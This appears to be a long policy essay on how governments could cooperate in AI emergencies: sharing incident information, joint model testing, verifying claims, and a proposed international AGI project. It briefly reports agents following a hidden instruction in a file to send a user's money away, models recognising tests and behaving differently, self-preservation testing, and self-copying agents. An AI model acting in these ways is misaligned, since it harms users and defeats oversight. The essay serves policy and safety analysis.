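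Zhang's case shows that a scientist can suffer for sharing results even when other countries are grateful. In 2024 he protested outside his laboratory after the centre where he worked evicted his team. Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab* reports that the authorities then seemed to back down. ABC News' *Toxic* reports that on January 6, 2020, before the genome was public, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus and barred researchers from working with him.

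### Indonesia withholds its flu samples

Countries have long sent flu samples to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates, and companies use the samples to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than almost any other country, announced that it had stopped sending any. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. In a pandemic, rich countries would probably buy most of the doses, and Indonesia might get none.

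Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists could not see how the virus was changing. But Indonesia's fear was reasonable. When a different flu caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine.

After four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. A vaccine maker that wants samples from WHO's network of flu laboratories must sign a contract and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, about half of its running costs. The contracts cover physical samples, but a company can now often start from a published genetic sequence, as Moderna did in 2020.

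### The unfinished annex

WHO's members tried to close this gap for other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO adopted on May 20, 2025. It aims to have participating companies supply WHO with 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests as they make them during a pandemic, at least half of this as a donation. But countries can't sign the treaty until they agree on an annex about access to pathogens and sharing benefits.

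Countries negotiating the pathogen-sharing annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. African countries want the country that supplies a pathogen to keep control of the samples and raw data, and they want users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different conditions for different users. Both proposals include binding contracts and an identifying number that stays with a sample and any genetic sequence obtained from it.

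The contracts remain the hardest problem. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable promises from the start. The EU and other rich countries object that such terms could slow early research, burden small companies and drive scientists to get their data elsewhere. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke raised the subject when talks resumed on September 14. That round ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes delegates as calm and closer together, though still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026), published on November 13, reports that governments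 again promised to finish by May 2027.

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks both sides are applying pressure at the wrong stage. A company can often get the same pathogen from another country, and it is hard to prove whose sequence went into a vaccine. Strict conditions on data also hinder scientists who are trying to help. Love would leave the data open and impose the obligations when a company seeks approval to sell its product, since no company can avoid that step.

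Requiring a company to share its technology in exchange for market access works only if the company needs the market. The *Financial Times* reported in 2022 that China had asked Moderna to hand over its vaccine technology as a condition of selling there. Moderna refused and stayed out of one of the largest markets in the world. Small countries would have to set their terms together.

### What carries over to AI

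Those who report an AI incident must not be worse off for it. Other countries may have to block a dangerous model, just as they may have to quarantine travellers, but they could promise beforehand to block only the faulty version and to lift the block once an agreed test shows that the repair works. Individual engineers also need protection. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory was ordered to close the day after he released the SARS-CoV-2 genome, and an engineer who expects similar treatment will keep quiet.

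Protection for reporting can't be unlimited, though. South Africa did nothing to cause Omicron, while an AI developer may have caused its own incident by skipping tests. Governments could protect the report and still punish the negligence if they prove it from other evidence. If reporting excused negligence, developers would have less reason to be careful, just as they have less reason when they expect to be rescued.

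Those who supply information will also want something in return. A hospital that sends records of a failure to a foreign developer, or a government that lets foreign engineers examine its networks, may fear that the developer will use the information to improve a product that the hospital or government can't afford. In the same example, a benefit worth half the harm the sender suffers by giving the warning would lower the point at which the sender speaks up from 20% to 10%. The obvious benefit to offer is the repair itself, which suppliers would get on the same day as everyone else. Governments could follow Love and make this a condition of selling AI in their countries, instead of trying to trace whose records led to which repair. They should also settle the terms early, since those for sharing pathogens are not yet agreed almost seven years after Zhang's post. Dividing the profits of a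 jointly built AGI would take a much larger negotiation.

The comparison with pandemics is weakest on what the sender loses by sharing. A genome gives nobody a lasting strategic lead, because any country with a patient can sequence the virus itself. China's CanSino began its first vaccine trial on March 16, 2020, the same day as Moderna, so publishing the genome put neither China nor the United States ahead. A frontier model's weights or training methods might give a rival months of progress, which it could use to build the next model. Moderna's manufacturing technology is a closer parallel to these, and the company did not share it even in exchange for access to the Chinese market.

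Rivals also can't discover the facts of an AI incident as easily as they can sequence a virus. Thai scientists would soon have sequenced the virus themselves even if Zhang had stayed silent, but only the developer has a misbehaving model's training records. Outsiders may therefore wait much longer for information if an AI laboratory withholds it.

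## Testing models together and checking each other's claims

A government that receives a warning or a remedy from abroad usually can't examine the AI model behind it, so it has to take much of what it hears on trust. That trust is better justified if its engineers have already tested models together with the sender's engineers. Each side then knows what the other means by a test score, and knows that the other knows this too, which game theorists call common knowledge. If Britain reports that an agent failed 40% of its containment tests, engineers in Tokyo can use the figure at once only if they know how the British run such tests.

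### Ten institutes and three exercises

Most joint testing between governments happens in a network of AI safety institutes. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

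The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). Two leading members had already changed their names that year. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentions a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is probably CAISI's latest name.

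The members have published three joint exercises:

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, June 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | For fraud and leaks, one closed and one open model, both unnamed |
| Material | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | For fraud and leaks, 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
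| Question | Do different institutes get the same score? | Do safeguards work outside English? | Do agents refuse harmful tasks and avoid mistakes with private data? |

The pilot is the most instructive exercise for anyone who has to check a rival's claim. Three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems. Singapore reported that it solved 89.9% of them, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. When the engineers shared their code and the model's answers, they found that their programs differed in how they extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On the reading test, the Americans spent more time improving their instructions to the model, and their score was more than nine points higher than Britain's. Rival governments could easily have mistaken gaps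 like these for cheating.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second exercise, safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. Defences against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Australia and Japan each reran the tests in one language on their own computers.

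Agents did much worse in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which gave them tasks such as obtaining a fake passport, or reading a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the smaller one in about 23%. Some of these failures were due to incompetence, since an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. With 156 tasks, chance can move a score near 46% by about eight points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. The institutes also had two other models judge the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human judges in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%, and both were usually too lenient.

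The United States helped lead the pilot but took part in neither of the 2025 exercises. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, translated material and judged answers. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. Both countries may have chosen this division of labour, and both learned from it. But a government that has only judged answers from models run by others may struggle to repeat a test by itself in an emergency.

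In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that all testers score answers the same way, but allows them to vary their instructions to find the most a model can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave, the tests engineers would most need if a system escaped control. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next.

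### Britain, the United States and 17 days in autumn

Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely than the network as a whole. In late 2024 their institutes tested two models before release and gave the developers their findings. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers the first, and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* the second. Each institute ran its own tests. In hacking, they disagreed both times about whether the new model was better than the best of the models they compared it with:

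| | American tests: new model | American tests: best comparison | British tests: new model | British tests: best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

The American figures cover 40 public challenges, so the first gap amounts to a single challenge. The British figures cover only the "apprentice" level of a partly private set. Neither institute was wrong, but a government that had seen only one set of results would have been too confident. Their results on safeguards agreed, as both institutes could get around Claude's. Even these allies kept some things back, and Britain did not publish its findings on biology.

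The two institutes can also work fast. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and their joint assessment of its hacking ability came out on July 23, four days before the planned release of its weights. NIST reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The British and American institutes needed no agreement with Beijing to test the model, because Moonshot had made it available to the public.

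By May 2026 the American institute had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their closed models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's institute has no legal power to demand access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a September Politico report that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The White House reversed its request after 17 days, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing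 of AI models* (2026).

The cooperation continues, but the US government has shown that it can interrupt it at will. An emergency could be over in less than 17 days. Britain has meanwhile strengthened its ties with other allies. In May it agreed to share information with Australia on frontier models' abilities, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes plans to explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges.

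### Competitors test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing* reports that each company gave the other access to versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

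A competitor makes a good tester because it knows where such models tend to fail and has no reason to be lenient. Its judgment may also be unfair because it is a competitor, but OpenAI and Anthropic both published their methods, which helps others check their findings. The models were already available to the public, which limited what either company could learn. The companies were still rivals, and that summer Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its rules against using the model to build competing products.

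A developer facing an emergency could use this kind of access to find out whether a competitor's models have the same fault. But the two companies needed time to agree on terms, and no American laboratory has tried it with a Chinese one. Exchanging testing practices, as Washington and Beijing plan to do, would be a more modest start.

### Scientific reports and their pace

Governments that don't test models can still share an assessment of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, drew on more than 100 experts, including some from China. The United Nations' scientific panel, which presented its first report in July 2026, has 40 members from every region. Tanner and colleagues note that its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The two reports largely agree on the risks,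 and on the lack of good ways to measure and reduce them before models are released. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reports were fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the panel behind the second.

Reports like these can settle arguments before an emergency. An official in Nairobi who gets a call about an AI agent copying itself doesn't have to spend the first hour asking whether that is possible. The reports also give governments without their own laboratory a source of information that no single company controls, and a list of experts to call.

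The UN panel and Bengio's group each publish a full report about once a year. The panel's next one is due before a meeting in May 2027, with shorter papers on particular subjects in between. Bengio's group published two short updates between its first and second reports, but even those came months apart. Both groups also rely mainly on published evidence, not on developers' private records. The UN panel warned that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

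### Four ways to check a claim

A government can check a claim about an AI system by **repeating the test**, which works best for open models. The pilot exercise suggests that the sender should provide its code and the model's answers along with the score, or the recipient may mistake a difference in method for a lie. For a closed model, the recipient needs access and has to know that it is testing the model people use. In April 2025, for example, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a public ranking differed from the one it released.

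If the two sides don't want to open their models to each other, they can ask a **neutral tester** to examine them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's institute could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Beijing might reply that the institute is not very neutral, because it depends on American companies' goodwill and tests Chinese models jointly with the Americans. Singapore may be more acceptable to both. China is also building its own arrangements. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations everywhere to pool their testing resources. A neutral tester may also be unavailable when needed. Britain's institute was partly out of action after an incident in its own hacking tests in August, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes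 the repairs.

A developer can show that it hasn't changed its records by **committing to them in advance**. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The developer adds a long random number r to its records m and publishes

C = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one follows the other. Nobody can work out the records from C, and the random number prevents outsiders from guessing likely contents and checking their guesses. If the developer later reveals r and m, anyone can recalculate C. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find different records with the same fingerprint. The developer can also combine the fingerprints of a million records in a tree, so that it can reveal one record and prove it belonged to the set by adding only 20 more fingerprints.

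Testers can use the same method to show that they chose their questions before seeing a model. But a fingerprint proves only that a file is unchanged. The developer could have falsified the records before committing to them, or committed to several versions and revealed the most convenient one. Random checks make falsification risky. If 1% of the records are false and an inspector compares 300 randomly chosen records with another source, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

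**Inspecting hardware** lets a country check a claim without relying on files. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use up to 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. An electricity meter can show that the chips are busy but not what they are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The owner would later show the training steps between fingerprints, and inspectors would repeat a random sample of them. Existing chips don't store these fingerprints by default, and both sides would need to trust the computer that repeats the steps. Bucknall and colleagues rated verification as one of the safer subjects for joint research, but research takes longer than most emergencies last.

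### Enough to verify, enough to harm

Hardware inspections also show how a country builds and guards its data centres. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this kind of exposure can prevent agreements. An agreement has to make each side's conduct visible enough to reassure the other, but whatever inspectors see may also help their government win a war. If no level of inspection can show compliance without revealing too much else, the sides keep arming, even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. They calculate that these cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

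Iraq had good reason to worry. American intelligence used the United Nations inspections of the 1990s to listen to Iraqi communications, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed the regime's security forces as well as suspected weapons sites.

The United States and the Soviet Union managed the trade-off better in 1988. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how to measure the explosions. The Soviets preferred to use seismometers at a distance, while the Americans wanted to lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable from the end, faster for a bigger explosion, and electrical pulses would show how quickly it was getting shorter. American officials thought the cable method was accurate to within about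 30% and that seismometers could be off by up to a factor of two.

But instruments so close to a bomb might also pick up signals that reveal its design. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side let the other try the method on one of its explosions, in Nevada on August 17 and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on September 14. They agreed beforehand on where the cable would go and what the equipment could record. They also used seismometers. Two years later they added detailed rules on measurement to the treaty, and it came into force. The rules required the visitors to bring two identical sets of equipment, so that the host could choose one for the measurement and take the other apart to look for spying devices.

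The experiment worked because the inspectors needed only one number, the size of the explosion, and the engineers could design equipment that measured little else. The two governments took more than half a year to prepare it. AI inspectors would usually need more than one number, but some of their questions have short answers, such as whether a model's score is above an agreed threshold. A sealed computer that both sides had examined could run the test and display only "yes" or "no". From 1996 to 2002, American and Russian experts worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on similar devices for checking warheads.

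### A state says it has stopped a dangerous model

Suppose an AI agent from country B has broken into hospital computer systems in country A. B announces that it has shut down and deleted the model, and A's government has to decide whether to reconnect the hospitals.

| What A could do | What it would learn | What B would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the addresses the agent used | Whether the agent is still active there | Nothing new |
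| Compare the fingerprint of the deleted weights with one that B published earlier | Whether B deleted the right file | Almost nothing |
| Meter electricity and traffic at the data centre B has named | Whether large-scale use has stopped there | The centre's capacity and habits |
| Do the same at all of B's large data centres | Whether large-scale use has stopped anywhere in B | The state of B's AI industry |
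| Search machines, read logs and question engineers | Whether anyone made a copy | Other models, training methods and security arrangements |

Suppose that A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is telling the truth. If B is, metering the named centre gives a clean result 95% of the time. If B is lying, the result is still clean half the time, because B can run the model elsewhere. A clean result therefore raises the chance that B is honest to

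0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 74%.

If A can meter every large data centre, and a lying B would get a clean result only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 93%. But B would have to show a rival its whole AI industry and may refuse even if it is honest, so A can't treat a refusal as proof of a lie.

Metering cannot rule out a small hidden copy. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fits on a portable drive, and 16 H100 chips have enough memory to run it. Together the chips draw about 11 kilowatts, too little to notice in the electricity use of a large data centre. A can hope to confirm that B has stopped running the model on a large scale, but not that every copy is gone.

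B can also make it impossible to prove that it is being honest. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons without inspectors present and kept poor records. For the next twelve years it could not convince the United States that the weapons were gone, and after the 2003 invasion American investigators found no stockpiles. If B deletes a model in the same way, it destroys the evidence of the deletion and the engineers' best chance of finding the cause. B would do better to stop the model, publish a fingerprint of the weights and keep one copy offline under seals that both countries can check. A might reasonably fear that B will break the seals some day, but it would know if B did.

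In the first days, B will probably accept only the first two or three checks in the table. Those may be enough to justify reconnecting a hospital that has also changed its passwords and blocked the agent's known addresses, because the hospital can easily be disconnected again.

### False alarms and lies

An alarm can be wrong even if the sender is honest and its instruments are good. Suppose that one suspicious event in a thousand is a runaway agent. A detector that recognises 99% of such agents, and wrongly reports 1% of everything else, will be right in only 9% of its alarms. Checking a second, independent source of evidence greatly reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm. On November 9, 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and called off the alarm within minutes.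 Someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. A country that receives an AI warning should likewise check its own network records before it shuts down anything important, and begin with steps it can undo.

Deliberate deception is harder to detect, because a liar will prepare for the obvious checks. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only then. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads. A developer could similarly train a model to behave well only when tested. A model may also recognise a test without being trained to. Seah and colleagues noticed several agents that seemed to recognise they were in a simulation, and one carried out a harmful task while warning that nobody should do it in real life. Like the West Virginia researchers, testers can check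 behaviour in ordinary use, by using a model through a regular customer account without announcing the test.

Governments will also need to tell an honest mistake from an invented emergency, or countries may be afraid to send early warnings. A country can make this easier by publishing a digital fingerprint of the records that prompted its warning when it issues the warning. If the danger turns out not to exist, a neutral tester can privately check those records against the fingerprint and judge whether they would have worried a competent engineer.

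## Building AGI in a joint international project

Countries would have less need to check each other's claims about an AI system if their engineers had built it together. In a joint project, several governments pay for research that their scientists do together, and the governments share ownership of the results. No group of governments has built a frontier model this way, so the evidence comes from proposals and from joint projects in other fields.

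### What the partners would pool

The most limited proposals would share only safety research. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe a project that would give safety researchers from many countries large computers and access to leading models. They worry that it could draw those researchers away from the companies that build the models, and that the companies might not give outsiders access to them.

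Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute in 2022, in which democratic countries would share money, data, computing power and staff for research that benefits the public. Such an institute could be very useful in a pandemic or a flood. It could do less about a frontier model that had escaped its operators' control, unless the developer gave the institute's staff access to the model.

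Other proposals would pool the development of AGI itself. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a highly secure laboratory that would be the only place allowed to build advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the United States much more control and is far more detailed, with a draft treaty. Forethought tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable, but presents the design as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

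### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought calls its design "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

| | Forethought's design |
|---|---|
| Founding members | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany |
| Other members | Any country or large company that buys shares and follows the rules. China may join but is not a founder. Neither is Taiwan, to make it easier for China to join |
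| Shares | 52% for the United States, 15% for the other founders together, 10% for all countries in good standing, 23% for sale |
| Votes | In proportion to shares, but companies have none |
| Who builds the AI | One or more companies under contract, with training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than they would otherwise be |
| Security | Half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches available to every founder's leaders. Encrypted weights, split among the founders |
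| Banned outside the project | Training runs above 10^27 operations without the project's permission |
| Penalty | Exclusion from all AI-related trade |

The United States could make most decisions alone because they need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). If companies bought all of the 23% for sale, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American share of the vote would be at least 52/77, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The founders' veto would then be the only limit on American power. Forethought's draft treaty leaves out this veto, so adopting it unchanged could give the United States control of every decision.

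The founders could split the weights by encrypting them and dividing up the key. Forethought doesn't specify a method, but a standard one hides the key K in a formula with five random numbers:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. Any six founders can work out the formula from their values and find K, but five learn nothing about K. This protects a stored copy well, but a running model is harder to protect because the computers have to decrypt the weights to use them, and a government could seize the computers. The kill switches are meant to deter the United States from seizing them.

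The limit of 10^27 operations would still allow a lot of ordinary AI development. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach it. A member could exceed it if inspectors confirmed that the new model could not do much of the work of AI research by itself. Because a limit on computing power gets weaker as training methods improve, Forethought would let the project change it.

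Members would share profits in proportion to what they invest. Countries outside the project that stayed below the limit and did not attack members would share 10% of the profits and receive access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would divide half of that 10% equally between these countries and the other half by population. If it made a profit of $1 trillion and 190 countries qualified, India would receive about $9 billion, or just over $6 per person, and Iceland about $265 million, or nearly $700 per person. India might not consider that enough to give up its own frontier models.

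### For and against

Forethought compares its project with the likeliest alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Drawbacks of an international project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Less risk that one country uses AI to set up a dictatorship; more legitimacy; a formal share of the gains for others; perhaps a larger lead, with more time to pause | More bureaucracy, which could let competitors catch up or lead to mistakes that end in an AI takeover; more people who could leak secrets |
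| Private companies under regulation | Probably a monopoly, so less racing and more time to deal with risks; perhaps better security | More concentrated power that someone could abuse; less innovation |

It also considers a project led by the United Nations, which would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China. Forethought thinks governments are less likely to agree to such a project, and that a deadlock in the Security Council could paralyse it.

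The argument about having more time depends on what the project does with its lead. In the race models, a lead makes development safer only if the leader uses it to be more cautious. Forethought proposes starting with larger training runs, which would bring AGI closer, and accepts this in return for the ability to stop later. That seems risky, since governments that had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a training run would be under pressure to use the result.

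The design also does least to promote sharing between the countries that find it hardest. Britain and Japan already exchange research with the United States, but China would have to accept an American majority or stop building frontier models. Forethought recognises that racing or conflict could follow if China stayed out.

The United States would also need a reason to join. The other founders could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines used to make advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the best of these machines. Forethought admits such threats seem far-fetched now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country is about to get AGI first.

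### Four earlier projects

| | What partners shared | What stayed national | From proposal to operation | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Particle accelerators and published results | Universities, national laboratories and all military work | 1949 to 1957, about 8 years | Its largest machine went almost a fifth over budget, then broke down nine days after starting in 2008 and was out of action for 14 months |
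| ITER, the fusion reactor | The reactor and what its members learn from it | The manufacture of most parts, and national fusion programmes | 1985 to 2034 at the earliest, 49 years | From about €5 billion to more than €20 billion |
| International Space Station | Power, air, transport and crew time | Each partner's own modules, and rights to inventions made in them | 1984 to 2000, about 16 years | NASA first estimated $8 billion; the partners' total, on a broader count, exceeds $100 billion |
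| Intelsat | Satellites and the income from them | Ground stations and rockets | 1961 to 1965, about 4 years | An initial budget of $200 million, and service ten months after the agreement |

Supporters of a joint AI laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI". But CERN's founding convention forbids it from doing military work and requires it to make its results public. Its members could agree to this because discovering a new particle gives no country a military advantage. An AGI project would have to keep its most important results secret. Even CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

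ITER kept Russia as a member, along with China and the United States. It has been slow partly because every member wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. Factories in South Korea and Europe divided the work on the vacuum vessel, and the first sections arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned. Governments that wanted their own engineers to learn how to train AGI might split the work the same way.

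The space station partners avoided some of these problems by each owning their own modules. They agreed on how to connect the modules and did not have to explain everything inside them. A single AI model is hard to divide like that, but countries could divide a laboratory, each building its own models while sharing tests and emergency procedures.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that Intelsat is a better guide than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. Intelsat's voting rules are also close to what Forethought wants. Comsat, an American company, began with 61% of the votes and managed the system, but it needed some support from other members for important decisions. Permanent agreements replaced the provisional ones in 1973 and limited any member to 40% of the votes.

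Intelsat could start quickly because an American company, Hughes, had already built similar satellites. An AGI project could likewise hire a company that already has a frontier model. Intelsat is a weaker precedent for sharing control. The United States could let its share shrink because a smaller vote in a telephone network did not endanger it, but it may never feel that way about AGI. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Rival AGI projects would be more dangerous than rival satellite networks because they would be in a race.

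### Help from people who already work together

The International Space Station is the best evidence that a joint project helps in an emergency. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, NASA grounded its shuttles for almost two and a half years, while Russian spacecraft kept the station crewed and supplied. In December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, coolant leaked out of a Russian capsule docked at the station. The next month, the crew moved an American astronaut's seat lining from the damaged capsule to a SpaceX one so that he could leave in an emergency, and Russia sent a replacement capsule in February. The two countries' engineers had worked together for decades and knew each other's equipment.

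Engineers in a joint AI project would have the same advantages if an agent began copying itself. They would already have the weights, training records and tests, so they would not need to request them from abroad or apply for an export licence. They would know which colleague had designed the training task that went wrong, and they could try a repair on the model itself instead of on a similar model at a foreign laboratory.

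This depends on who does the work. Under Forethought's design, a contractor such as Anthropic or OpenAI would train the models. If the other governments sent only board members, they would have a vote in an emergency but few engineers who understood the system. A treaty could solve this by reserving places on the technical staff for every founding country.

The project would also have clear authority to stop its own work. If each of the nine founders can use its kill switch alone, any of them could act within minutes, but false alarms would be more likely. If each founder had a 1% chance a year of stopping the project by mistake, the yearly chance that at least one did so would be nearly 9%. That risk is probably acceptable for a training run, but less so for a model that hospitals depend on.

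Starting again would be much slower. Deploying a model is a major decision under Forethought's rules, so six governments might have to agree before the project could deploy a repaired model. The founders could delegate this decision in advance to a small technical team, but only for repairs that had passed agreed tests.

A joint project could do little about dangerous models whose weights people outside it have already downloaded.

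### One target and one fault

A spy would need to get into only one place to steal the best AI in the world, and every partner would bring people the others had not vetted. In the Manhattan Project, for example, the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, was trustworthy. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely copied the American design.

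Building AGI in one project instead of several also changes the risk from faulty models. Suppose any newly built frontier model has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault. If five laboratories build models independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one model has the fault, but only a 0.001% chance that all of them do. With one project, both figures are 10%. One project is therefore safer if a single faulty model could cause a catastrophe, but several are safer if the world will need a sound model to help fix a faulty one, or if hospitals need another supplier to switch to. Real laboratories use similar methods, so their faults are less independent than in this example.

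One of Forethought's main hesitations is the concentration of power. Its series discusses whether the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, and Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies for this reason. Nine founders are a better safeguard than one, provided they keep their veto. But if the nine agreed to treat a country outside the project badly, that country would have no other AGI to turn to.

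### Starting in the middle of an emergency

The four earlier projects each took at least about four years to go from proposal to operation. Allies have occasionally worked much faster in war. In September 1940, British scientists showed American colleagues the cavity magnetron, a device that made compact, powerful radar possible. By November, a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was developing radar sets with it, and one of the British visitors stayed to help. Britain shared one of its most valuable secrets because it needed American factories.

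Two months is still far too long for an emergency that lasts days. Britain also had a working magnetron to share, and was nearly an ally of the United States. Wartime sharing may not last, either. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, but Congress cut off most of the exchange in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb.

Another note in Forethought's series proposes an international convention that would begin when AI reached certain levels of ability. The United States would pause frontier development for one month while governments drafted treaties. Forethought thinks this could be feasible if governments agreed quickly enough, but is unsure about enforcement and the technical details. A month would be enough to sign a short agreement that diplomats had already prepared, but not to settle who owns AGI.

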